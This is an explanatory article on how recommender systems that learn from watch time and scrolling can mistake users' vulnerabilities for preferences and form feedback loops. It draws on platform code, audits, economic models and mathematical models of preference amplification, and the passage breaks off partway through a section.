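# How recommender systems that learn from watching and scrolling can amplify users' vulnerabilities

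## How does a recommender learn from what people watch, and how does a loop form?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of an online service sees, such as the videos on TikTok's For You page, the posts in a feed on X or the suggestions beside a YouTube video. Social networks, streaming services, shops and search engines all use them, and a single service often runs several. These systems learn mainly by recording what people click, how long they watch and what they scroll past, and they use those records to choose what to show next.

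Recommendations shape what people watch, and what they watch shapes the next recommendations, which creates a feedback loop. The loop is convenient for someone who lingers on guitar lessons, but it is more troubling when people linger for reasons they would not endorse. A person with an eating disorder may stare at pictures of very thin bodies, and a person in a low mood may watch one sad video after another. Researchers use the word vulnerability for a state or trait that makes certain content or use harmful to the person who has it. A vulnerability can produce the same viewing times as an ordinary interest. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, warn of loops in which a recommender treats a passing expression of distress as a lasting interest.

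### How a feed comes together

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by a working group of academics and former platform staff, divides the recommendation process into four stages. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts what remains, sometimes billions of items, to a pool small enough to examine closely. Ranking scores each candidate for a particular user at that moment. Re-ranking then adjusts the results, for example to stop one account or one type of post from filling the screen.

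Candidate generation has to use little computation per item because it covers so many items. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains the usual method. The system gives every user and every item a list of numbers, called a vector, and measures the match between them by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products. If a user's vector is (0.9, 0.1) and a film's is (0.8, 0.3), the match is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.75. Real vectors have many more entries, and engineers do not decide what the entries stand for. The system learns the values from past interactions, so people with similar histories end up with similar numbers. One entry might happen to track a liking for horror films, and another could track a mood, even if no one at the company had named it or looked for it.

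The ranking stage works more slowly on far fewer items. A model estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways: to like it, reply to it, share it, hide it, or keep watching. In a common design the platform then multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one response (or a predicted quantity, such as seconds of viewing), each w is the weight the platform has chosen for it, and S is the score that determines the item's place. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the predictions, which can be right or wrong, from the weights, which reflect the platform's judgement of what each response is worth. They also point out that, because the score is a sum, a high value for one response can make up for a low value for another. A video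 with a long predicted viewing time can score well even if the predicted probability of a like is zero.

The user then scrolls, and the software logs what happens. The user's recent actions become input to the next request, so the feed can shift within one sitting. Over a longer period, engineers retrain the model on all users' logs, which changes how it makes predictions.

The logs only record responses to items the system has shown. If they contain no sign of interest in a topic, the user may dislike it or may never have seen it, a problem De Pasquale and colleagues call exposure bias. Items near the top of a feed also get more attention because of their position. A recommender trained on these logs therefore learns some effects of its own earlier choices as if they were the user's preferences.

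A slower loop runs through the company's staff, who test changes on a share of users and keep the ones that raise the chosen measures. One such measure is engagement, meaning behaviour that a platform tries to predict or increase, such as watching, liking, commenting and returning. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a new source of candidates that TikTok introduced in two launches. Together the launches raised engagement with the targeted kind of content by about 4.1%, and the second raised general engagement by 0.0111%, or about one part in nine thousand. A company that can detect a gain that small can choose which changes to keep based on very small differences in how people behave.

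### Why platforms prefer to watch than to ask

An implicit signal is behaviour from which the platform infers the user's interest, such as watch time, a pause or a quick scroll past. An explicit signal is a preference that the user states on purpose, by answering a survey, choosing a topic or pressing "not interested". Likes and follows fall somewhere in between. Many researchers count them as explicit because they take a deliberate tap, but Moehring and colleagues class the like as an impulsive, effortless signal, unlike a considered answer to a question.

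Recommenders get more implicit signals, such as viewing time, than explicit ones, such as likes. Someone who scrolls through 250 short videos produces 250 viewing times and may not press a single button. Implicit signals are also available immediately, require no extra effort from the user, and cover obscure items that hardly anyone rates. Services funded by advertising have a commercial reason to use them as well. Moehring and colleagues note that longer use brings in more advertising revenue and more data for targeting advertisements, which makes further engagement more valuable.

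Moehring and colleagues place signals on a scale from ambiguous to clear. Dwell time (the time a person spends on an item before moving on) and watch time are at the ambiguous end, while surveys and user controls are at the clear end. They advise platforms to rely more on deliberate and stated signals, but to keep impulsive behavioural signals where research shows that they predict well what users value.

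Until 2012, YouTube chose its suggestions largely by views, which it counted by clicks, so it rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. That year it switched to watch time, reasoning that a person who stays with a video probably got what the title promised. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, a 2016 paper by the Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, describes the resulting system. One neural network narrowed millions of videos to hundreds, and a second ranked those by expected watch time. The engineers trained the first network on completed views instead of thumbs-up votes because YouTube had far more completed views. Using watch time corrects for clicks that viewers regret within seconds, but not for an hour of viewing that they regret the next morning.

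### A formula in use: X

X was the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in such detail, beginning in 2023, but for a long time the releases lacked the most informative part, the real weights used to score posts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version backwards from the visible timeline and found a pipeline that gathers about 1,700 posts and scores each by a weighted sum of predicted responses. All 30 weights in that release were set to a default of zero, and the real values were stored elsewhere. Outsiders could therefore see which responses X predicted, but not which ones it rewarded.

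In August 2026 X published the working weights. By then the predictions came from a model called Phoenix. *x algorithm*, xAI's description accompanying the code, describes Phoenix as a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) based on xAI's language model Grok. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's AI-assisted reading of the August release, counts about sixty predictions for every post. A few thousand candidate posts enter the system, 50 remain after scoring, and 35 reach the screen.

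The table applies six of those weights to one post and one viewer. The predictions in the third column are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Predicted response | Weight, August 2026 | Invented prediction | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Replies | 5 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Likes | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Dwell time, per second | 0.004 | 20 seconds | 0.080 |
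| Presses "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Reports the post | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 |
| Total | | | 0.140 |

Dwell time has by far the smallest weight in the table but makes the largest contribution to the score. It is measured in tens of seconds, while most of the other responses are rare, so their probabilities are small fractions. If the predicted stay were 40 seconds instead of 20, the score would rise by more than half, to 0.220, with no change in the chance of a like or a reply. The example cannot establish how much dwell time counts on X, because the figures on a live request also depend on how the model scales its predictions. It does show why a weight of 0.004 is not evidence that watching hardly matters. X also gives a weight of exactly zero to whether the viewer paused at all, so only the length of the pause adds to the score.

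The formula multiplies each weight, including the large negative ones, by the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action. It does not count what other people have already done. A report needs a large weight to affect the score at all, because the predicted chance of one is tiny. A claim that circulated after the release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), misreads the weights in a similar way.

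After computing the sum, X's system adjusts the score in several ways. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. The system can also raise one post that few people have seen, from an author with a small following, to around fifteenth place, which gives it a chance to learn something new. A final step trades some score for variety. X's feed therefore ranks posts by more than predicted engagement, and any account of runaway narrowing has to consider how these adjustments limit it.

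The weights change over time. Li and Gao report that a reply had a weight of 13.5 in the 2023 formula, compared with 5 in August 2026. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of the early December 2026 release, the X user Mick gives weights of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Although both weights grew, the penalty measured in likes fell from about 86 to about 79. Published code is also limited evidence, because outsiders cannot confirm that it is the code that runs, as Bekavac and Mayer stress. Mick found one relevant switch missing from the December release.

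### What watching does on TikTok

Researchers have had to infer from outside TikTok how much watching matters to its recommendations. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) used a test-account audit, in which researchers run artificial accounts with scripted behaviour and record what the platform shows them. They ran the accounts in pairs in January and February 2025, and each account scrolled through 250 videos a session for four sessions about a day apart. One account in each pair behaved the same way throughout. The other chose certain videos, either at random or by hashtags about topics such as food, gaming and pets, and watched them longer, liked them or followed their creators.

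Watching was the strongest influence, ahead of following and liking. The feeds of the two accounts grew less alike between the first 125 videos and the last 125 only in the watch experiments. Watching part of a video had little effect, and watching it twice had only slightly more effect than watching it once. When accounts played the chosen videos four times, the share of videos on their topics rose markedly. Earlier audits had ranked following first, with watching and liking about equal. In some of those audits, according to Mosnar and colleagues, the scripts had watched the videos of interest for less time than the other videos.

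Their result needs caution because the feeds diverged by only about one to two percentage points on a measure that counts shared hashtags, and the pattern disappeared when the team used the popularity of the videos instead. A more serious problem emerged when they requested the accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law. The watch histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The accounts had used TikTok's website, not its app, and the site may never have passed those actions on to the recommender. Watching may therefore have appeared to influence the feed more than liking only because the recommender did not receive most of the likes. The evidence is stronger that watching alone, without any taps, is enough to change a TikTok feed, and this is the finding that matters for people in a vulnerable state.

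### Three things that can change

As the loop turns, a feed that fills with one kind of video may reflect a change in any of three things.

The first is the system's estimate of the user, the numbers that represent the person in the model. This estimate can change while the person stays the same. For example, when a lifelong chess player opens a new account, the estimate is at first based on no information about them, then gradually becomes more accurate.

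Exposure, meaning what the system shows the user, is separate from the estimate. It can change without any new information about users, as when X alters a weight overnight or creators upload many videos about one event.

Preference drift is a change in the user's own preferences over time. It may come from the feed or from a bereavement, a new friend or growing older.

De Pasquale and colleagues keep these apart in their mathematics. They model the user and the recommender as two linked systems, each with an internal state and an output. The recommender's state holds its estimate, and its output is the exposure. For the user, with x standing for the internal state, r for the recommended content and y for the visible behaviour at step t, they write:

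xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, rₜ)

yₜ = g(xₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, what people see can change what they are like. In the second, behaviour (y) depends on both the person (x) and the content (r). A platform observes only y. If someone's viewing of sad videos doubles, the total viewing time doesn't show whether x changed or r now contains twice as many sad videos. An audit that uses scripted accounts, like that of Mosnar and colleagues, can measure only exposure, because those accounts have no preferences to shift. To detect preference drift, researchers need real people and a measure of what those people want other than what they watched.

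### An illustration with made-up numbers

Suppose that sad videos start as 10% of a feed, and that the user always watches each one 1.5 times as long as any other video. Suppose also that each update multiplies the ratio of sad videos to other videos by 1.5. The ratio starts at 10 to 90, or 1 to 9, so after n updates it is 1.5ⁿ ÷ 9.

| Updates | Odds of a sad video | Share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
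| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 46% |
| 10 | 6.41 | 86.5% |

The rule amounts to giving each kind of video a share of the next feed equal to its share of the viewing time in the last one. At the start, sad videos are 10% of the feed and take up 14% of the viewing time. They therefore make up 14% of the next feed, where they take up 20% of the viewing time. By the tenth update, their share of the feed has grown greatly, and they account for 91% of the viewing time. If the system bases its estimate of the user's preference on total viewing time, that estimate has also risen greatly, even though the user still watches a sad video 1.5 times as long as any other video.

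This does not require a strong preference. If the user watched sad videos only 10% longer than others, sad videos would still pass half of the feed, after 24 updates instead of six. The share keeps growing because each update applies the same preference to the previous feed, much as compound interest builds on the previous balance. In the six-update example, a system that measured viewing time per video and always applied the ratio to the original 10% share would raise it to 14% and leave it there.

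The example leaves out boredom, variety rules like those in X's code, and changes in the user's preferences in response to the feed, each of which would change the curve.

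## Why can watch time mistake a weakness for a preference?

The arithmetic in the example with sad videos did not depend on why the user watched them for longer. People may keep watching a video because they enjoy it, because it alarms them, because it touches a private worry, or because they find it hard to look away, and the log does not record the reason.

Economists call a want inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference, as opposed to a stated preference, which is what people say they want. Recommenders that learn from watch time rely on revealed preference. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) test this reasoning on an imaginary "smart" pantry that observes what its owner eats and restocks itself to match. They assume that the maker sells it like any other appliance, so nobody profits from overeating. The pantry might correctly predict that its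 owner will finish a packet of biscuits at midnight, and still be wrong to order another. A recommender can make the same mistake even if it predicts perfectly what someone will watch next, so better predictions do not solve the problem.

### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically. It begins with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A considerate host refills it, although the guest was hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right. Like the host, the platform in the model aims only to improve the user's welfare but misreads the user's behaviour. The problem would therefore remain even if a company stopped caring about advertising revenue.

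The user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. The model needs four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self still wants more.
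- q, the span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- p, which the economists call moreishness, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still getting something out of the content. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Those items have no value to the reflective self and each uses up time worth W. The expected session length T and the expected net benefit S are therefore:

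T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app, so S and T are both zero. The platform can measure T but not S.

The next table uses invented values: q is 0.9, v is 1.5 and W is 1. Only the moreishness changes from row to row.

| Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length (T) | Net benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
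| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Sessions grow longer from the first row to the fifth, while the user benefits less and less. At 15 items, the longest session the platform can obtain this way, the user is no better off than if the app did not exist. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, engagement peaks exactly where the benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point the user quits, so a company tracking engagement would see steady growth and then an abrupt departure.

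The platform could also have reached an average session of 15 items by offering content that stays interesting for longer. With no moreishness and a span of about 0.933, the average session is the same length, but the user's net benefit is 7.5 rather than zero. The platform cannot tell these two users apart from session length alone.

In the model, if more moreish videos are also more valuable, some increase in moreishness can leave the user better off, although too much still does harm. Engagement can also mislead when no impulse is involved. A long series of instructional videos may hold a learner for hours when one short clip would have answered the question. Maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

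These results show that more engagement can mean less welfare, but they don't show how often it does. The model doesn't measure how moreish TikTok or YouTube is. It also leaves out habits, since the user's tastes stay fixed, and it assumes that the user can judge fairly well what a visit will be worth.

### Obsession as a strong signal

*Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025) describes a related argument by Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral student at Cornell University. People obsessed with a subject engage with it more intensely than people who merely enjoy it, so they send the recommender its strongest signals. The recommender responds with more of the same, which deepens the obsession and strengthens the signals. Firullo began thinking about this after opening Instagram for entertainment while struggling with an eating disorder and finding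 little except videos about food and exercise.

Firullo's other examples include online gambling and a person with cancer who opens Instagram to escape. That person would like cat videos but gets advertisements for cancer treatments because of earlier searches. The person had searched out of need, not obsession, and the system treated that need as an interest.

The argument also covers a harm that the two-selves model cannot represent, because that model gives each item a value independent of the items around it. Firullo is concerned with posts, such as smoothie recipes or abdominal exercises, that are acceptable individually but harmful when a feed contains little else. A moderator who examines the posts separately has no reason to remove any of them.

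The phrase "cursed equilibrium" comes from game theory. In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) define it as a situation in which each player correctly predicts how often the others will take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others privately know. They use it to explain the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to overpay. This original meaning doesn't involve an escalating loop, but it suits Firullo's subject rather well. A recommender can predict viewing times accurately without accounting for the possibility that a long viewing time depends on something only the viewer knows, such as a diagnosis.

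For now this is a hypothesis. Firullo presented it at a Stanford conference in the autumn of 2024, but it appears to be public only through that talk and the interview, with no paper that sets out a model or data. Its central premise, that obsessive users send stronger signals than contented ones, is plausible but needs measuring, because a happy amateur guitarist can also watch lessons for hours.

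Some users describe their feeds in similar terms. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) reports on design workshops whose participants complained of sudden emotional shifts in their feeds. They believed that the algorithms exploited their interactions, but also that the same mechanism sometimes gave them support. Such accounts are good evidence of how a feed feels, but they only weakly support claims about how the software works.

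### How far do behaviour and wishes diverge?

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want by surveying 806 users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant. The team also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed, as a chronological baseline. Participants then read the roughly twenty tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

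Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the ranking's choices to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely answers vary). But they rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers angrier, by 0.37. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed, so the ranking that kept people there longer was also selecting political tweets that they wanted less.

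These differences are modest, and the overall one favours the algorithm. The study also cannot isolate watch time, because Twitter's formula in 2023 combined ten predicted responses, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than the Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. Engaging with an unwanted political tweet also need not be compulsive, since a person may answer an infuriating post once, wish it had never appeared, and easily put the phone down.

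A more direct test of self-control uses the total time people spend. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomised experiment with two treatments. One temporarily paid people to reduce their social media use, and the other let them set limits on their own future screen time. The second is more revealing because people who are content with their use have little reason to restrict it. Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that the sample was roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 and that both treatments took place in 2020.

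The limits reduced use substantially. The payments' effects continued after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems. Participants also reported being less likely to lose sleep, or to use their phones to procrastinate or to distract themselves from anxiety, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

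The 31% is a model-dependent estimate, and it leaves more than two-thirds of use to other explanations. It also measures how long people used the apps, not which posts they saw, so it cannot show how much of the excess use the ranking caused. The figure is still troubling for a system that learns from viewing time. If it is about right, people would not have spent nearly a third of the logged time on the apps if they had had more self-control, and the system learns from that time as it does from the rest.

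### Does YouTube follow an emotional choice?

Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, used 560 artificial accounts to test whether YouTube's recommender responds to the emotional tone of what people choose. Each account started from one video about news, fitness or gaming, or from one picked at random. It then chose whichever of YouTube's next 20 suggestions had the transcript that best matched an assigned emotion, and repeated this for about 100 steps. Control accounts started from the same videos and chose at random. As a further check, some accounts chose by a meaningless criterion, the proportion of the letter h in the transcript, and picked the video with the highest.

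The table shows how much more of the sought-after quality YouTube's suggestions contained for these accounts than for the controls.

| Starting video | Anger | Positive tone | Letter h |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | +138% | +49% | +32%* |
| Fitness | +271% | +41% | +27%* |
| Gaming | +116% | +4%* | +25%* |
| Random | +90% | +46% | +20% |

An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

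Accounts that chose angry videos clearly received angrier suggestions. But the percentages exaggerate the contrast with the other columns, because the researchers scored anger and positive tone with different tools. Relative to the usual spread of scores, the increases among the news accounts were 0.73 for anger, 0.50 for positive tone and 0.34 for the letter h. YouTube presumably doesn't select videos for the letter h, so part of the increase probably comes from the procedure. Videos resemble the videos that lead to them, so an account that always picks the highest-scoring one will drift towards higher scores. Positive tone also rose significantly from three of the four starting points, which the paper's discussion plays down.

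An account's viewing history usually weakened the effect, although Habib and Nithyanand had expected it to do the opposite. Suggestions for signed-in accounts generally scored 6% to 9% lower for anger than suggestions requested for the same videos without signing in. The video on the screen therefore accounted for most of the reinforcement. To isolate the effect of history, the researchers requested suggestions beside a fixed set of videos that the accounts had not chosen for their emotion. Beside news videos, accounts with an angry history got suggestions about 14% angrier than the controls did. The increases beside gaming and random videos were smaller and could have been due to chance.

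A system can therefore reinforce an emotion without having learned much about the person feeling it. Habib and Nithyanand suggest that YouTube's recommendations to signed-out viewers reflect the combined behaviour of earlier viewers. If many people went from one angry video to another, YouTube may recommend the same path to the next viewer, whatever brought that viewer to the first video. The audit did not test the effect of lingering on a video, because it added videos to its accounts' watch histories without varying watch time.

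### The case for trusting behaviour

Defenders of engagement can point out that surveys miss a great deal. Facebook said in 2018 that tens of thousands of people a week opted in to its user surveys, at a time when it had more than two billion users. People also find it hard to describe their tastes in advance. Someone who has never heard of a style of music cannot ask for it, but a few minutes of listening may reveal a lasting interest. The Twitter study gives this view some support, since participants on the whole liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly better than the chronological ones. Behaviour is therefore worth using as evidence of what people want. But even if it is right on average, it can be badly wrong about a particular subject or person, and it does not show which minutes people wanted to spend.

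Stated preferences can also be aspirational. A subscriber may ask for documentaries and then enjoy a comedy on Friday night, and it isn't obvious that the request was the more sincere preference. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without proving it, that a person's reflective preferences are their actual ones, and a critic may reject that assumption. Considered wishes aren't always high-minded, either. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what participants said they wanted, hostility declined mainly because participants saw fewer attacks on their own political side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

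However, aspiration cannot explain all the evidence. The Twitter participants judged particular tweets they had just read, not an ideal reading list. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who could set limits used their phones less, and setting a limit is as much a choice as scrolling. If someone sets a limit in the morning and resents it at midnight, both reveal a preference, and observing more behaviour will not settle which preference a recommender should serve.

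Platforms also reply that they do not rely on engagement alone, since they survey users and track whether people return over the long term. Firullo, too, thinks that companies profit from happy users who come back. Retention does provide information that session length lacks, because in the two-selves model the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But the user in the table opens the app just as readily for a net benefit of 1 as for a benefit of 5, so moreishness can destroy most of the benefit before retention falls.

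The warning comes sooner when users differ. If the time of one user in the table were worth 1.2 instead of 1, that user would leave once the average session contained more than 2.5 unwanted items, while the others would stay until it contained more than five. A platform that saw longer visits from a shrinking number of visitors would have reason to suspect its content. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend this comparison, but it works only if people judge correctly what a visit is worth to them. Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how habits form. A person with a strong habit may return every day, and a platform relying on retention figures will then mistake the habit for satisfaction.

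Milli and colleagues expected retention to act as a safeguard. Because platforms test whether their rankings keep users coming back, they predicted that Twitter's ranking would leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, anxiety and sadness.

Surveys come closer to providing the missing information because users report directly how satisfied they are. A platform could compare satisfaction after short and long sessions. If it rose with session length at first and then fell, that would suggest content that is valuable but hard to stop watching. Averages may still hide harm to the most vulnerable users, because average satisfaction can rise when a change pleases 97 users out of 100 and feeds a compulsion in the other three. To notice those three, a platform would have to look separately at groups such as the people who spend the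 most time on a single theme.

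## When does the loop escalate, and when does it settle?

In the example with the sad videos, the feed changed but the user did not, whereas real people may change as they watch. If someone likes a subject more after each video, the loop speeds up. If the subject becomes tiresome, the loop slows down or reverses. Researchers have built mathematical models of both cases to find out which conditions lead to each result. A theorem about such a model shows only what follows from the model's assumptions about people, so those assumptions matter as much as the results.

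### Interest that grows with each click

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, set up a model at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that later researchers have extended and criticised. They represent a user's interest in an item by a number, μ, which is positive for a liking and negative for a dislike. The probability of a click is the sigmoid of that number, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability:

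P(click) = σ(μ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−μ))

An interest of 0 gives a click probability of 50%, an interest of 2 gives 88%, and an interest of −2 gives 12%. Seeing the item then changes the interest by a small amount, δ:

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + δ if the user clicks

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ − δ if the user does not

Interest in items that the system does not show stays where it was.

Suppose δ is 0.01 and the interest is 0.5. The user clicks 62% of the time, so the interest rises by an average of 0.01 × (0.62 − 0.38), or 0.0024, per showing. At an interest of −0.5, the user clicks 38% of the time, and the interest falls by an average of 0.0024. At zero, the rises and falls balance, but a few chance clicks are enough to start a climb. Mild likings and dislikes therefore both tend to grow stronger.

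Jiang and colleagues measure how far a user's interests have moved from their starting values by squaring the change in each interest, adding the squares and taking the square root. They call the system weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to exceed any given limit at some time, even if it later shrinks, and strongly degenerate if it eventually exceeds any given limit and stays above it. For example, a person who repeatedly tosses a coin to decide whether to step left or right will, given unlimited time, get a thousand steps from home but also keep returning home, so the walk is only weakly degenerate.

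Their two theorems treat each item separately and assume that the system never stops showing it. Roughly, weak degeneracy follows if each change in interest depends only on the current interest and randomness, and there is always some chance of a further step away. Strong degeneracy also needs high interest to tend to rise and low interest to tend to fall.

Weak degeneracy is less alarming than it sounds, because a long enough run of chance outcomes can satisfy it even when interest keeps drifting back to zero. Strong degeneracy is closer to what people fear from a runaway feed. Both describe what happens over infinite time, and the theorems don't establish how soon a user's interests will move far.

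Jiang and colleagues also simulated a system that showed five items at each step, and compared five ways of choosing them. An oracle with access to the user's true interests always showed the top five, another method chose at random, and three learning algorithms estimated interests from clicks. Interests moved away from where they started fastest under the oracle and slowest under random choice, with the learning algorithms in between. A more accurate recommender can therefore make the problem worse, because it concentrates on items the user already likes, and showing those again is most likely to bring another click.

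However, adding a little noise to the oracle's knowledge made degeneracy faster, and only larger amounts slowed it. This is possibly because slight errors bring in items just below the top five, and the user's interest in those items then starts to grow too. The simulation also drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half of the items a click lowered the user's interest. Interest in those items tends to return to zero, and the movement away from zero comes from the rest.

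### One number decides a simple case

Jiang and colleagues also analyse a simpler rule in which interest changes by a fixed proportion at each showing:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k) × μₜ + b

Here k is the rate at which existing interest produces more interest, and b is a constant push that does not depend on interest. In the table, b is zero and interest starts at 0.5.

| Showings | Interest if k = 0.1 | Click probability | Interest if k = −0.1 | Click probability |
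|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 3.36 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

The two users differ only in the sign of k and see the same item equally often, yet one becomes almost certain to click and the other loses interest. Any positive k makes interest grow without limit, while any k between −2 and 0 makes it settle. If k is between −2 and −1, interest swings between liking and dislike before settling. The recommender controls how many times the item is shown in an evening, and so how quickly interest grows or settles, but the sign of k depends on the user.

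Settling can still be harmful, because a moderate taste may have grown into a strong one by the time the loop stops. If b is 0.2 and k is −0.1, interest comes to rest at b ÷ 0.1, or 2, and the user clicks 88% of the time. If k is positive, a non-zero b creates a tipping point instead. When k is 0.1 and b is −0.1, interest rises steadily if it starts just above 1 and falls steadily if it starts just below, so a small early difference between two people can decide where each ends up.

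### When the system chooses and generalises

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object to two simplifications in the DeepMind model. The model has no rule for how the system picks items, and its theorems assume that every item keeps appearing. It also treats items as unrelated, whereas a real recommender uses a click on one cookery video to predict interest in another.

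The team, from Harvard University and Facebook, therefore gave each item a score, s, using the vector matching described earlier. The system predicts a probability of σ(s) that the user will like the item, and then picks items partly at random. A setting called β controls how strongly the system favours high scores. At very high values of β, it shows only the top-scoring item.

The main assumption is about the user. Kalimeris and colleagues suppose that people's reactions are always somewhat stronger than the system predicts, in the direction of its prediction. For positive scores, the gap is:

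actual probability − predicted probability = γ × (1 − σ(s)) × 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

The sensitivity γ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for people who are easier to influence. With γ at 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the actual chance is about 79%. Because likes are more frequent than predicted, the system raises its score. At a score of 2, it predicts 88.1%, and the actual chance is only about half a percentage point higher. The formula reflects the idea that people with a firm opinion can't be influenced much further. For negative scores, the user likes the item even less often than predicted.

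Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, there is only one fixed point, where neither the system nor the user changes any more. At that point, the user's vector, the set of numbers the system holds for that person, is all zeros, so the system has no view of the person at all. This point is unstable, and from any other start the vector grows longer at every update. If the features of the items are uncorrelated, every positive score rises and every negative score falls. The claim in Facebook's public summary of the research that no fixed point exists is slightly too strong.

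The result follows closely from the assumption that people always react more strongly than the system predicts, since the system can then never catch up. But scores that always rise may rise extremely slowly, and in this model the gap between reaction and prediction shrinks very fast as scores rise. Kalimeris and colleagues leave open how fast the scores grow.

Their simulations are more informative about exposure. In one, 1% of 100,000 items stood for problematic content, and the simulated users began with a leaning towards it. The chance that the system would show these users a problematic item kept rising, even when the researchers cut the share of such items to 0.1%. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones contributed to this, because liking them raised the scores of similar items. Feeds narrowed more for more sensitive users. A higher β also narrowed the feed faster, although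 with the artificial items it slowed the growth of the user's vector, which represents their estimated preference.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on a real video recommender at Facebook, with 37,000 users in each group. Borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules permit, had made up an average of more than a quarter of the videos these users saw over a week. For one group, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Those users saw fewer of them than the control group, and the difference grew over the three weeks. Their likes, comments and other interactions increased by up to 2%.

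A feedback loop would produce a growing difference like this one, whether the users' tastes were changing or only the system's estimate of them. The extra engagement suggests that the recommender had been showing too much of this material even for the purpose of increasing engagement.

### When preferences move towards the feed

The models so far allow interest to grow without limit. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, instead keep the strength of a person's preferences fixed and let their direction change. They represent the person by a vector p and the item by a vector q, both of length 1. The product p·q is the person's affinity for the item, from −1 for complete dislike to 1 for a perfect match. After each item the preference becomes:

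p + η × (p·q) × q

and the model then rescales it to length 1. The number η sets how impressionable the person is. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, a pattern that researchers on opinion call biased assimilation.

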